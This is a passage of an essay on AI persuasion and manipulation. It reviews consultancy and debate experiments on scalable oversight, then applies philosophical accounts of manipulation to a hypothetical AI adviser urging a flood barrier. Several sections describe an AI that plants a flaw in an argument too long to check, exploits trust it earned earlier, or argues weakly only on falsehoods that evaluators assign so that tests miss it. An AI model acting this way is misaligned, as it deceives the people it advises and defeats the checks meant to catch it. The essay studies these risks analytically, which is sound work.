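| 25% | 5% | 20 points | 83% | 44% |

The last two persuaders have the same truth advantage, but being convinced by the weaker one is much better evidence that the answer is true. When someone convinces nearly everybody, his success is weak evidence, so the success rates for true and false answers matter as well as the difference between them.

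### What people would have answered anyway

Most of the relevant experiments use consultancy, a set-up in which a single AI argues to a judge for one assigned answer, true or false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes scoring such set-ups by how much more persuasive the AI is when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. Scoring by how often the judge ends up right can mislead, because current models mostly give true answers, so a judge who believed everything they said would do well.

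In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading others. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, optical illusions and future events, and earned money for right answers. Some chatted with Claude and others with a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

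Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 43 points. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a gap of 50 points.

Most of that advantage would exist without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader who said nothing would have been counted as successful 70.2% of the time with true answers and 29.8% with false ones, an advantage of about 40 points. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Averaged over true and false answers, quiz takers were right 68.8% of the time with Claude and 70.2% with a human persuader, the same as people working alone, so the conversations did not help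 them tell true answers from false ones.

One remedy is to count only the conversations in which the adviser disagrees with the person at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that allow this. In the study, 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with help from GPT-4o. When the AI consultant disagreed with a judge, the judge adopted its view 74.7% of the time if it was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong, a truth advantage of 24 points.

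Even so, judges who changed their minds ended up right only about 47% of the time. The consultant was right in 83 of the disagreements between judge and consultant and wrong in 140, which works out to about 62 judgments changed from wrong to right and 71 from right to wrong. The consultant took sides at random, and the judges' first answers were right more often than the consultant was, so a disagreement was a sign that the consultant was wrong.

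### An adviser that was always wrong

Over many conversations, people might learn which advisers to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each.

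The researchers told the adviser, an AI model, to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. It was right in all of the first four conversations with some participants and wrong in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion hard by having the adviser argue for the wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly. This was the fifth question, chosen for each student as the correct answer they were most confident in (95% on average). Half the students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation. The table shows what share of the students who talked with the adviser gave up their correct answer.

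| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to trust the accurate adviser more. Without it, the adviser that had always been wrong succeeded 48% of the time and the one that had always been right succeeded 38% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, where the last question was one people were unsure about, the two advisers succeeded 89% and 90% of the time.

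The students behind the 67% were giving up correct answers, so the figure is not simply good news about learning. They had good evidence that the adviser was reliable, and it then used the trust it had earned to mislead them. In Gorin's Trust Me case, someone likewise gives sound advice for months in order to tell one lie.

People could also know that an adviser was poor and follow it anyway. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its side on the last question. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. If the same were true of the councillor, she could not tell version D of her case, the honest mistake, from version B, the deception.

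Liu and colleagues found that people learned somewhat during their quiz. Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, and people who had stayed confident in a right answer against its advice followed it less afterwards, though they may have just known more. Unlike Jones and colleagues, Liu and colleagues paid people for accuracy, so people may be quicker to notice a bad adviser when they have money at stake.

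### When the truth helps

Jones and colleagues also looked at whether advisers persuade better when they argue for the truth, using only disagreements in which the adviser's record gave no clue about whether it was right this time. The four experiments included 677 such conversations with an AI. The AI won 81% of those in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood.

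The advantage for true answers depended on how confident people had been. According to the researchers' fitted model, an AI would persuade someone who was 50% confident in a wrong answer 83% of the time, and someone who was 50% confident in a right answer 82% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%, so confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong.

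Even with the larger gap, being persuaded by an AI is only weak evidence that the new answer is right. If a listener is 90% confident on a subject where such confidence is right only half the time, and an AI changes her mind, her new answer is about 56% likely to be right (77/137). That assumption is not extreme, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong on these questions, which the researchers chose to be tricky. The councillor has no firm view about soil strength, so she is closer to the person for whom the advantage was one point.

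Some people in the third experiment saw only a line naming the AI's answer, with no reasons. On the early questions, these hints persuaded people without feedback 25% of the time when the answer was true and 32% when it was false. Conversations persuaded such people 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. Discussion may therefore expose some falsehoods, at least to people who know enough to question the AI.

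In the fourth experiment, some people talked to another participant instead of the AI, which by then was GPT-5. On the last question, human advisers won 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, a 32-point advantage for the truth. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a 15-point advantage. The difference between the two advantages could be chance, and so, just barely, could GPT-5's advantage. There were only 140 last conversations with GPT-5, and a standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a 15-point gap takes about 140 arguing for the truth and another 140 arguing for a falsehood.

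The human advantage may come partly from people being bad at lying. The researchers assigned sides regardless of what the advisers believed, and advisers who had to argue against their own first answer won 74% of the time when that answer was wrong and 26% when it was right. Those who argued for what they believed won 56% and 43%. People find it hard to defend a claim they think is false, but a trained AI system may not.

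AI models sometimes concede when arguing for a falsehood, which can look like a truth advantage. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5. Across all the AI conversations, the models conceded in 8% of those where they argued for a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 where they argued for the truth. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. When the researchers removed the concessions, the 10-point advantage shrank and narrowly lost statistical significance, though the link with people's confidence did not weaken. Removing them may also understate the truth's advantage, since a falsehood is weaker if an adviser cannot keep defending it.

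Models may also argue better for whatever they already lean towards, which on factual questions is usually the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. The models won more often when they defended the position they had earlier chosen in response to a neutral question. Truth cannot explain the difference, since no answer was the true one. The judge was another AI model, so people might react differently, but the result suggests that a model that leans towards a falsehood could argue more persuasively for it than for the truth. A developer who trained a bias into a model might therefore remove the truth advantage measured on today's models.

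### Adding an opponent

In a debate, the judge also hears the case against each answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy using 507 human judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

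Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single copy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident. Of them, 20.0% switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 22.5% switched from right to wrong. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance, but it also finished about nine points above the other group.

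Three other experiments with human judges allow a similar comparison. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy without or before one adviser, then with one | Accuracy without or before debate, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Liu and colleagues, quiz with Claude | 70.2% → 68.8% | not tested |
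| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The exception is the earliest experiment, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI could read. Unlike in the other experiments, a program checked the AI's quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones, so the judges could rely on part of what the AI told them. The judges also began with no knowledge of the story, so even a consultant arguing for the wrong answer might reveal something useful.

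In the other experiments, a single adviser did not help on average, and two opposed advisers helped somewhat where researchers tried them. But Carro's judges still decided against the true side of a debate about 42% of the time. All these debates concerned claims that an informed opponent could rebut in a few hundred words, and none tested an obfuscated argument.

Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss a question after reading a debate. Discussion barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Panels of AI judges sometimes moved towards the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that wrong answers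 may be more persuasive among identical judges, but they had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may just have stuck more closely to their instructions.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve

AI models have become more persuasive than very skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

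The models seem to have won by saying more in less time. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours against the AI that beat them. The experiment cannot show whether AI persuades better toward true answers, because the policies had no right answer. But a persuader who makes many claims quickly leaves the listener less time to check each one.

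The evidence suggests that a single adviser's advantage when arguing for the true answer shrinks as the adviser becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, or consultant, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. In debates, however, more persuasive debaters had a larger truth advantage, and their judges were right more often.

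Comparisons between humans and AI support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In Liu's quiz, Claude beat the paid humans by 3.5 points when it argued for the truth and by 10.3 points when it argued for a falsehood. In Jones's fourth experiment, the AI won more often than people did and had about half their truth advantage. Part of the difference in Liu's quiz arises because the human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time with true answers, which left Claude little room to do better there but plenty with false ones.

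That arithmetic is also a reason to expect the advantage to shrink as persuaders improve. A persuader who wins 95% of the time with falsehoods can have a truth advantage of at most five points. Better persuaders could avoid this only if their skill helped them much less with falsehoods than with truths. That seems to happen when an opponent can reply, but there is little sign of it with a single adviser.

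### What a good score leaves out

The truth advantage applies to one kind of persuader talking to one kind of listener about one kind of question. In Rahman's experiment, the same AI had an advantage of 17 points with judges who held mainstream views and 33 points with sceptics. A model might have a large advantage on trivia and none on soil mechanics. The advantage also cannot be used to tell whether an adviser is lying in a particular conversation, since an AI that succeeds 80% of the time when arguing for true answers and 20% of the time when arguing for false ones still convinces some people of falsehoods.

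If evaluators made the adviser in version C argue both sides of many questions, the measure would identify it, because it argues just as well for whatever pleases. The measure could miss version B, because an adviser might argue poorly for falsehoods that evaluators assign but skilfully for the few it chose itself, or it might recognise that it was being tested.

Outside experiments, nobody assigns the adviser a side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the term "open consultancy" for a set-up in which the AI picks the answer it will defend. Suppose the adviser picks the right answer 95% of the time, and convinces listeners 60% of the time when it is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. A listener it convinces should then be about 95.4% confident, but she could have been 95% confident before hearing the argument. Nearly all the support for her belief comes from the adviser's record, and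 whether that is a good enough basis for it is a question about trust more than about persuasion.

To test whether an AI persuades better toward true answers than toward false ones, evaluators need to know the right answers. Whether a cheaper flood barrier will hold has a right answer, but whether a town should accept a slightly higher flood risk to keep its library open does not have one in the same sense, and much of the persuasion that worries people is about questions like that. Even among factual questions, the most important are those where the AI knows more than anyone who could mark its answers. Evaluators would have to measure the difference on questions they can answer and assume that it carries over to the rest.

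A persuader could also score well while bypassing people's reason. An adviser that invented a midnight deadline only when it knew the barrier was safe might succeed 90% of the time when arguing for true answers and 10% when arguing for false ones, but the councillor would still have reason to resent the pressure.

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers arguing for the true answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told his partner that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity. Anyone convinced by that counts as successfully persuaded of the true answer, although their reason for accepting it was false.

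## What other accounts of manipulation say about uncheckable arguments

The person who heard that helium makes a balloon defy gravity weighed a reason and accepted it, so by the bypassing test nobody manipulated them. Other accounts define manipulation by what was wrong with the reason, or by what the persuader knew, intended or cared about. The four versions of the councillor's case differ in these respects, but her reasoning is the same in all of them.

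Philosophers have not settled on any of these accounts. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length theory of manipulation in 2025, and they disagree about whether anyone can define it. De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a debate between the two in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Commentaries by four other authors are due in March 2027.

### Bad reasons disguised as good

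In 1995 Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers someone "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her definition with others that treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle's 1996 version covers more than arguments. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less to the choice. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that the shortfall is typically against the person's own interest.

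Version B, where the adviser knows that the barrier will fail, fits Mills's definition exactly, even if the argument is obfuscated and the adviser itself cannot find the bad step. The adviser could honestly defend any single step, but it knows that the argument as a whole is faulty, and Mills's definition covers faulty arguments as well as bad reasons.

Barnhill's condition is harder to apply, because the councillor is voting on other people's behalf. If she lives on a hill and pays local taxes, she may gain from the cheaper barrier even if it fails. It would be odd to conclude from this that the adviser had not manipulated her.

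Trickery accounts differ over how to judge whether a reason or belief is faulty. Mills and Noggle's 1996 account go by the persuader's own view. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. Others, including Jason Hanna, go by the facts, and Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

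The choice makes no difference to version B, but it does to version D, the honest mistake. The adviser in D believes all 200 steps, so judged by its own beliefs, it has given the councillor nothing faulty. If the facts alone decide, it has manipulated her by giving her one false step, and every honest person who gets a calculation wrong would be a manipulator too.

Judging manipulation by the facts can also excuse an adviser that tries to deceive. An adviser might miscalculate, wrongly conclude that the cheaper barrier will fail, and build what it thinks is a flawed case that the barrier is safe. If the supposed flaw is in fact correct engineering, the councillor ends up with a true belief and a sound argument for it, even though the adviser was trying to deceive her.

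So the persuader's own view seems the better standard, but by that standard version C is not manipulation, because an adviser trained to please does not know that its reasons are bad. The factual standard is no better, because under it this adviser is at fault only when the argument that pleased people happened to be wrong.

Noggle's 2025 theory, the Mistake Account, extends the idea to nagging and other forms of pressure. Someone who gives in to pressure against their better judgement also makes a mistake, so on this account manipulation is influence that works by inducing mistakes. Taken literally, this definition also covers version D, because an honest error can induce a mistake just as a lie can. To exclude version D, the definition needs the older requirement that the persuader is trying to produce the fault.

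### Good reasons from someone who doesn't care about them

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues against the trickery accounts with a case adapted from Gorin. A politician who does not care about the environment discovers that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, even though they are right to accept good arguments and none of their beliefs about the environment is faulty.

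A defender of the trickery account could say that the voters have broken a different rule, one against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this is nearly circular, since manipulation would then be the attempt to make somebody break a rule against being manipulated. He concludes that philosophers have looked in the wrong place, and that manipulators are distinguished by something they fail to do.

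In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and who disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for it. Klenk paraphrases the typical manipulator as thinking that they would have used the method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

Under Klenk's definition, someone can care whether people have good reasons and still manipulate them. A parent may be sure that a child has good reason to go to bed and still pick whatever method gets the child upstairs fastest. Klenk accepts that the parent manipulates the child, but adds that this kind of manipulation is often permissible. The definition is meant to identify manipulation, not to determine whether it is wrong.

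Klenk originally called the missing concern carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he renames it indifference, because "carelessness" had made people picture lazy manipulators, while the usual picture is of a careful schemer. The new name matters for version D. An adviser that does its sums sloppily but is trying to show the councillor why the barrier is safe is careless in the everyday sense, but not indifferent in Klenk's.

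His account makes the most difference in Version C. Training selected the adviser's way of arguing because it won approval, so any good reason an argument reveals for choosing the cheaper barrier is a by-product. Version C therefore counts as manipulation even when the argument is sound.

How much harm an adviser's indifference to the truth does depends on how well the audience can check the arguments. If the argument is sound, the councillor has arguably lost nothing, and neither have the voters, who got good arguments and a politician who may well keep her promises. But the voters were protected by their own judgement. If they can tell good arguments from bad, an indifferent politician has to use good ones, since nothing else works. The councillor cannot tell, so an indifferent adviser could persuade her with bad arguments too.

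### Reasons, weaknesses and clusters

Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Reason-responsiveness is a property of the listener's belief, but Gorin's definition applies to the process that produces the influence. In version B, the adviser would have argued for the cheaper barrier whatever the river records showed. The same is true in version C, but it is unclear whether anybody did this deliberately, since the developers may have believed that people would approve of true answers.

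Renzo's account also requires the manipulator to intend the interference with someone's response to reasons. On his view, people can respond badly to reasons even by doing the right thing, if they do it for the wrong reason. The account therefore covers an adviser that knows the cheaper barrier is safe but supports it with an argument it knows is bad, perhaps because that argument is easier to follow. A test based only on whether the councillor's conclusion was true would not detect this. Version C falls outside the account unless the system or its developers intend the interference.

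In one of the earliest analyses of manipulation, from 1978, Joel Rudinow defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Version B involves deception, so it counts as manipulation under this definition. Whether the other versions count depends on whether being unable to follow an engineering argument is a weakness, and on what it means to play on one.

Cohen doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clear examples to a greater or lesser degree. The resemblance depends on features such as whether the persuader:

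- intends to operate the person like a mechanism
- gets into their head
- exploits their psychological vulnerabilities
- hides what is going on
- has effects on them that they do not want
- departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Version B has nearly all of these. The adviser has to predict which steps the councillor can check so that it can plant the flaw where she won't find it, and she expects honest advice. Version C has some, since the councillor neither knows nor would expect that the adviser's arguments follow approval. Version D has only the unwanted effect and the adviser's advantage in knowledge, however much that counts for. Version A has hardly any.

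The table applies each account to the four versions. "Yes" means that the adviser manipulates the councillor.

| Account | A: sound argument | B: adviser knows it is false | C: adviser trained to please | D: honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing test | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery, by the adviser's own view (Mills, Noggle in 1996) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trickery, by the facts | No | Yes | Only if the argument is flawed | Yes |
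| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | Depends on what counts as playing on a weakness | Yes | Depends on the same thing | Depends on the same thing |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Yes | Only if somebody did it deliberately | No |
| Intentional interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes | Only if somebody intended it | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
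| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Hardly at all | Strongly | To some extent | Slightly |

All the rival accounts classify version B as manipulation, which the bypassing test cannot do, and most do not classify the honest advisers in A and D as manipulative. They differ mainly on version C.

Cohen's answer to that disagreement is probably the most accurate description of how people use the word "manipulation", but it is the least useful to a developer deciding whether to release a system, because it sets no threshold on the scale. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so even influence that scored high could be legitimate.

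### Whether being unable to check is a weakness

No layperson can assess 200 steps of engineering. Whether that limit is a weakness matters for Rudinow's definition but need not matter for the others. If it is a weakness, even an honest expert who addresses laypeople may be exploiting it.

Google DeepMind's account of manipulation includes exploiting mental shortcuts, which supports also counting the exploitation of people's inability to check an argument. Nearly everyone relies on mental shortcuts, so a limit can be ordinary and still be open to exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether it is manipulative for a surgeon to exploit the fact that patients are likelier to agree to an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than to one described as having a 10% fatality rate.

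An adviser will always know things that the councillor doesn't, but that is no defence for hiding a flaw it knows about. The encyclopedia entry answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

On the other side, a lack of knowledge is different from a bias. Someone whose decision changes when a doctor says "10% die" instead of "90% survive" has reasoned badly, because the two phrases carry the same information. A councillor who accepts an engineer's advice on soil lacks knowledge, but she has not reasoned badly. Everybody is ignorant of almost every subject, so if her ignorance counts as a weakness, doctors, teachers and lawyers manipulate people all day, and the definition no longer distinguishes manipulation from expertise.

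A fluent explanation pushes people who cannot check an argument towards accepting it. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people surer of an answer without making them better at judging it. This weakens the otherwise good point that a bias pushes people in a predictable direction, while ignorance seems to leave them equally open to true and false arguments.

An account of manipulation that ignores the limits on what people can check misses cases where an adviser exploits those limits without saying anything false. Suppose an adviser correctly believes that the cheaper barrier is safe. It has a 12-step argument that the councillor could follow and would want to question, but it gives her a sound 200-step argument instead because it expects her to tire and stop asking questions. It has told her nothing false and offered no bad reasons, so this is not manipulation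 under Mills's definition. But it has exploited her inability to check the argument, and she could fairly complain about that.

Rudinow's phrase "playing on" suggests a way to count that case as manipulation without counting every expert's argument as manipulation. An honest engineer's audience has the same limits, but he takes them into account only to make his argument easier to follow. One could therefore ask whether the adviser would still offer its argument if the councillor could see everything the adviser sees.

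- In version A it would, although she would no longer need the help.
- In version D it would, and it would be glad when she pointed out the mistake.
- In version B there would be no point in offering it.
- The adviser that wanted to tire her out would have no reason to prefer 200 steps to 12.

An adviser shaped by approval, as in version C, would make whatever argument pleased this better-informed councillor, which might be one for a different barrier.

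The imagined listener has to see everything. A competent engineer would not be enough, because an obfuscated argument could fool him too, and a deceptive adviser would then be willing to show it to him. Answering the question also requires knowing what the adviser would do in a situation that never arises. This is a serious problem, though Klenk's and Gorin's accounts share it.

### Sound reasons with something left out

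An adviser can also mislead by leaving facts out of a sound argument for a conclusion it sincerely believes. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the example of Anna, who is strongly pro-choice and is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she deliberately doesn't mention them.

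Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim. She believes the claim is true and justified. She knows a true piece of evidence that the other person might take as important support for the opposite view. She deliberately leaves it out for fear that it will mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

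Version A becomes a case of this if the adviser knows that a barrier of the same design once collapsed in another town, but says nothing because it worries that the councillor will overreact. Suppose that barrier collapsed because its builder used the wrong concrete, which has no bearing on the new one. The councillor's conclusion is true and every step of the argument is sound, so the silence isn't manipulation under the bypassing test or Mills's definition. It might be under Klenk's account, because the adviser chose silence for its effect on her vote, although it meant the rest of its argument to show her good reasons.

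Breakey thinks the omission wrongs the listener in three ways. First, she has not consented to it, and it fails what he calls a sunlight test because it works only while she doesn't know about it. Second, it treats her as someone who cannot be trusted to think a fact through. Third, it fails to respect her capacity to govern her own life, which for the councillor includes deciding how to vote.

The conditions leave room for ordinary advocacy. A persuader may put her strongest points first and may skip some objections if she is short of time, but that excuse doesn't hold in a long discussion. Putting an awkward fact in small print is no better than omitting it. What the audience expects also matters. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, customers know that a salesperson is trying to sell them something, and nobody expects a science teacher to raise conspiracy theories.

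If the company that makes the cheaper barrier supplied the adviser and told the councillor so, she would know to look elsewhere for the other side. The same omission would then probably not be rational manipulation, but it would be if the adviser presented itself as neutral. Breakey notes that persuaders do better when they seem to be honest brokers, which gives them a motive to leave their role unclear. People's expectations of AI systems are often unclear, and he thinks an arguer in such a setting can wrong someone without realising it.

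The omission is worse when a layperson cannot check the argument. The collapsed barrier may be the only fact in the discussion that lets her ask a sharp question, such as what went wrong there and why it could not happen here. Without it, she has only 200 steps of soil mechanics that she doesn't know how to question.

But an adviser with enormous knowledge will know many true facts that the listener might misread, and adding them all would make the argument even harder to check. Breakey's conditions help a little, because they apply only to facts that the persuader has in mind and expects the listener to care about, so no one has to search their memory for awkward facts. Limited time is hardly an excuse for a system that writes a page in seconds, though the person who has to read the page does have limited time.

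Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, go further and argue that persuasion can be fully rational and still be wrong, in the sense that it needs a justification. They define rational persuasion narrowly, to cover only uncontroversial cases. On their definition, someone rationally persuades you if they get you to adopt an attitude solely by giving you reasons for it, you adopt it because you recognise at least some of those reasons, and they intend all of this.

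Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude. Telling a person that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it, though it may seem to. Version A, where every step is sound, can therefore meet the definition, but version D cannot, because one thing the adviser gave the councillor was not a reason. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so version D may still be rational persuasion of some other kind. The councillor cannot tell by thinking about the argument whether she has been rationally persuaded in their sense.

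They then list features that make influence wrong, including interfering with a person's ability to decide for themselves, treating them as less than an equal, and inducing them to make mistakes "intentionally or carelessly". Because the list includes carelessness, it covers version C whenever the adviser's argument is bad, even if no one shows that the adviser meant harm. Treating someone as less than an equal describes what the adviser does when it wears the councillor down with a sound but needlessly long argument. In another paper, Mitchell argues that communicators who choose which audience sees which arguments can mislead people even when using only rational persuasion.

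Separating the two questions makes the definition of manipulation less important. Barnhill similarly suggested in 2022 that people working in applied ethics often have less need to agree on what manipulation is than on which feature of an influence is troubling and whether it really is a problem. For the councillor, the troubling features are a known falsehood in version B, indifference in version C, and a concealed fact in the collapsed barrier case.

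### Applying the accounts to an AI

Most of these definitions refer to what the persuader knows, intends or does deliberately. People disagree about whether an AI system knows or intends anything or acts deliberately, but two of the accounts apply whether or not it does.

On a trickery account, manipulation requires only that what a system asserts differs from what it works out. An evaluator who could read the calculations of the adviser in version B would find that difference, whatever their views on machine minds.

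In his 2024 essay, Klenk replaced intention with function, so an influence can be non-accidental because its function is to affect people, even if nobody intends the particular result. For example, hard-to-cancel subscriptions have the function of locking customers in, and YouTube's "watch next" recommendations have the function of keeping people watching. When YouTube's system offers an extremist video, the explanation does not depend on whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

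An account of manipulation that drops intention needs some other requirement, or it will include too much. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and her colleagues develop such an account and test it on a man called Daniel. Another person's influence floods him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp and her colleagues are optimistic that they can revise their definition to exclude this case and still cover algorithms. Klenk's account excludes it if the effect on Daniel was an accident.

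Version C fits the functional reading well. The adviser argues as it does because similar arguments won approval, and this would be true even if the adviser had no aims and its developers had only good ones. An evaluator could establish this by examining how the developers trained the system.

The same reading may count far too much AI writing as manipulative. Training on human ratings is common, so much of what conversational AI systems write functions partly to win approval. Klenk himself notes the danger of classifying all generative AI as manipulative. But training usually has several objectives. If developers also reward a system for answers that somebody can check, it will be partly sensitive to reasons, and it makes more sense to ask how sensitive it is than whether it is indifferent to them.

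He suggests comparing the method a persuader chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Evaluators can run a version of this comparison on an AI system. They could give the adviser altered soil data, on which the cheaper barrier fails, and see whether it still recommends that barrier to a councillor who plainly hopes to hear that it is safe. Unlike a human adviser, a fresh copy of the AI would not remember the first conversation.

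It is easy to state the comparison backwards, as Klenk does when he applies it to a meditation app in (Online) Manipulation. He asks whether the designers would have used their reminders even if the reminders had revealed no reasons for being mindful, and writes that the reminders are manipulative if the answer is no. By his own definition, they are manipulative if the answer is yes, because a manipulator would have used them anyway.

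Klenk also suggested there that most AI systems could not aim to reveal reasons, because they did not understand causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. This is less plausible now that AI systems write long proofs that a computer can check. The question now is whether training gives a system any incentive to show people good reasons when bad ones would also work.

### From the listener's mind to the persuader's conduct

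Klenk argues that a test of manipulation should look at the persuader. He objects to the view of Susser and colleagues that manipulation is hidden influence. On that view, a car salesperson who slyly appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer notices, so whether manipulation has taken place depends on how alert the buyer is. Klenk thinks this implies that victims who could have seen through the trick are partly at fault. He also thinks it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating manipulators.

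These complaints also apply to the bypassing test, and they are more pressing when people cannot check an argument. A buyer can learn to spot flattery, but no course in critical thinking would have enabled the councillor to find the flaw in version B.

Moving the test has a drawback, though, because Klenk's definition covers what it is to manipulate someone but not what it is to be manipulated, a separate question that *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) takes up. The two may not occur together in version C, where it may be easier to say that something has gone wrong with the councillor's belief than to say who has wronged her. In version D, nobody has manipulated her on most accounts, but she still votes for a barrier because of a bad argument.

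The accounts that judge versions A and B differently rely on facts about the adviser that the councillor cannot observe. She can apply Mills's or Klenk's definition only if someone gives her evidence about the adviser that does not come from its argument.

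## Judging the adviser when the argument cannot be judged

People often have evidence about an adviser even when they can't follow the adviser's argument. A patient who knows no anatomy can still learn that a surgeon has done an operation 400 times and that nearly all the patients recovered. Perhaps the councillor can likewise respond to the quality of her adviser. If she would have put less trust in an adviser with a worse record, her belief is reason-responsive, although her reasons are about the adviser rather than the soil.

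### When trusting is more rational than checking

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended this kind of trust, arguing that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. This holds even if she has never done the research, lacks the talent to learn how, and doesn't understand the evidence. He pointed out that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done the experiment, and many contributors to such papers don't know how the team arrived at a given number.

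Hardwig thought that people who took Kant's advice and thought for themselves on every subject would end up with cruder, less tested beliefs. In his view, a layperson can raise objections, but she should let the expert judge them, even if they still seem good to her. On this view, a councillor who reads about soil for a weekend and then overrules a competent engineer has made her belief worse.

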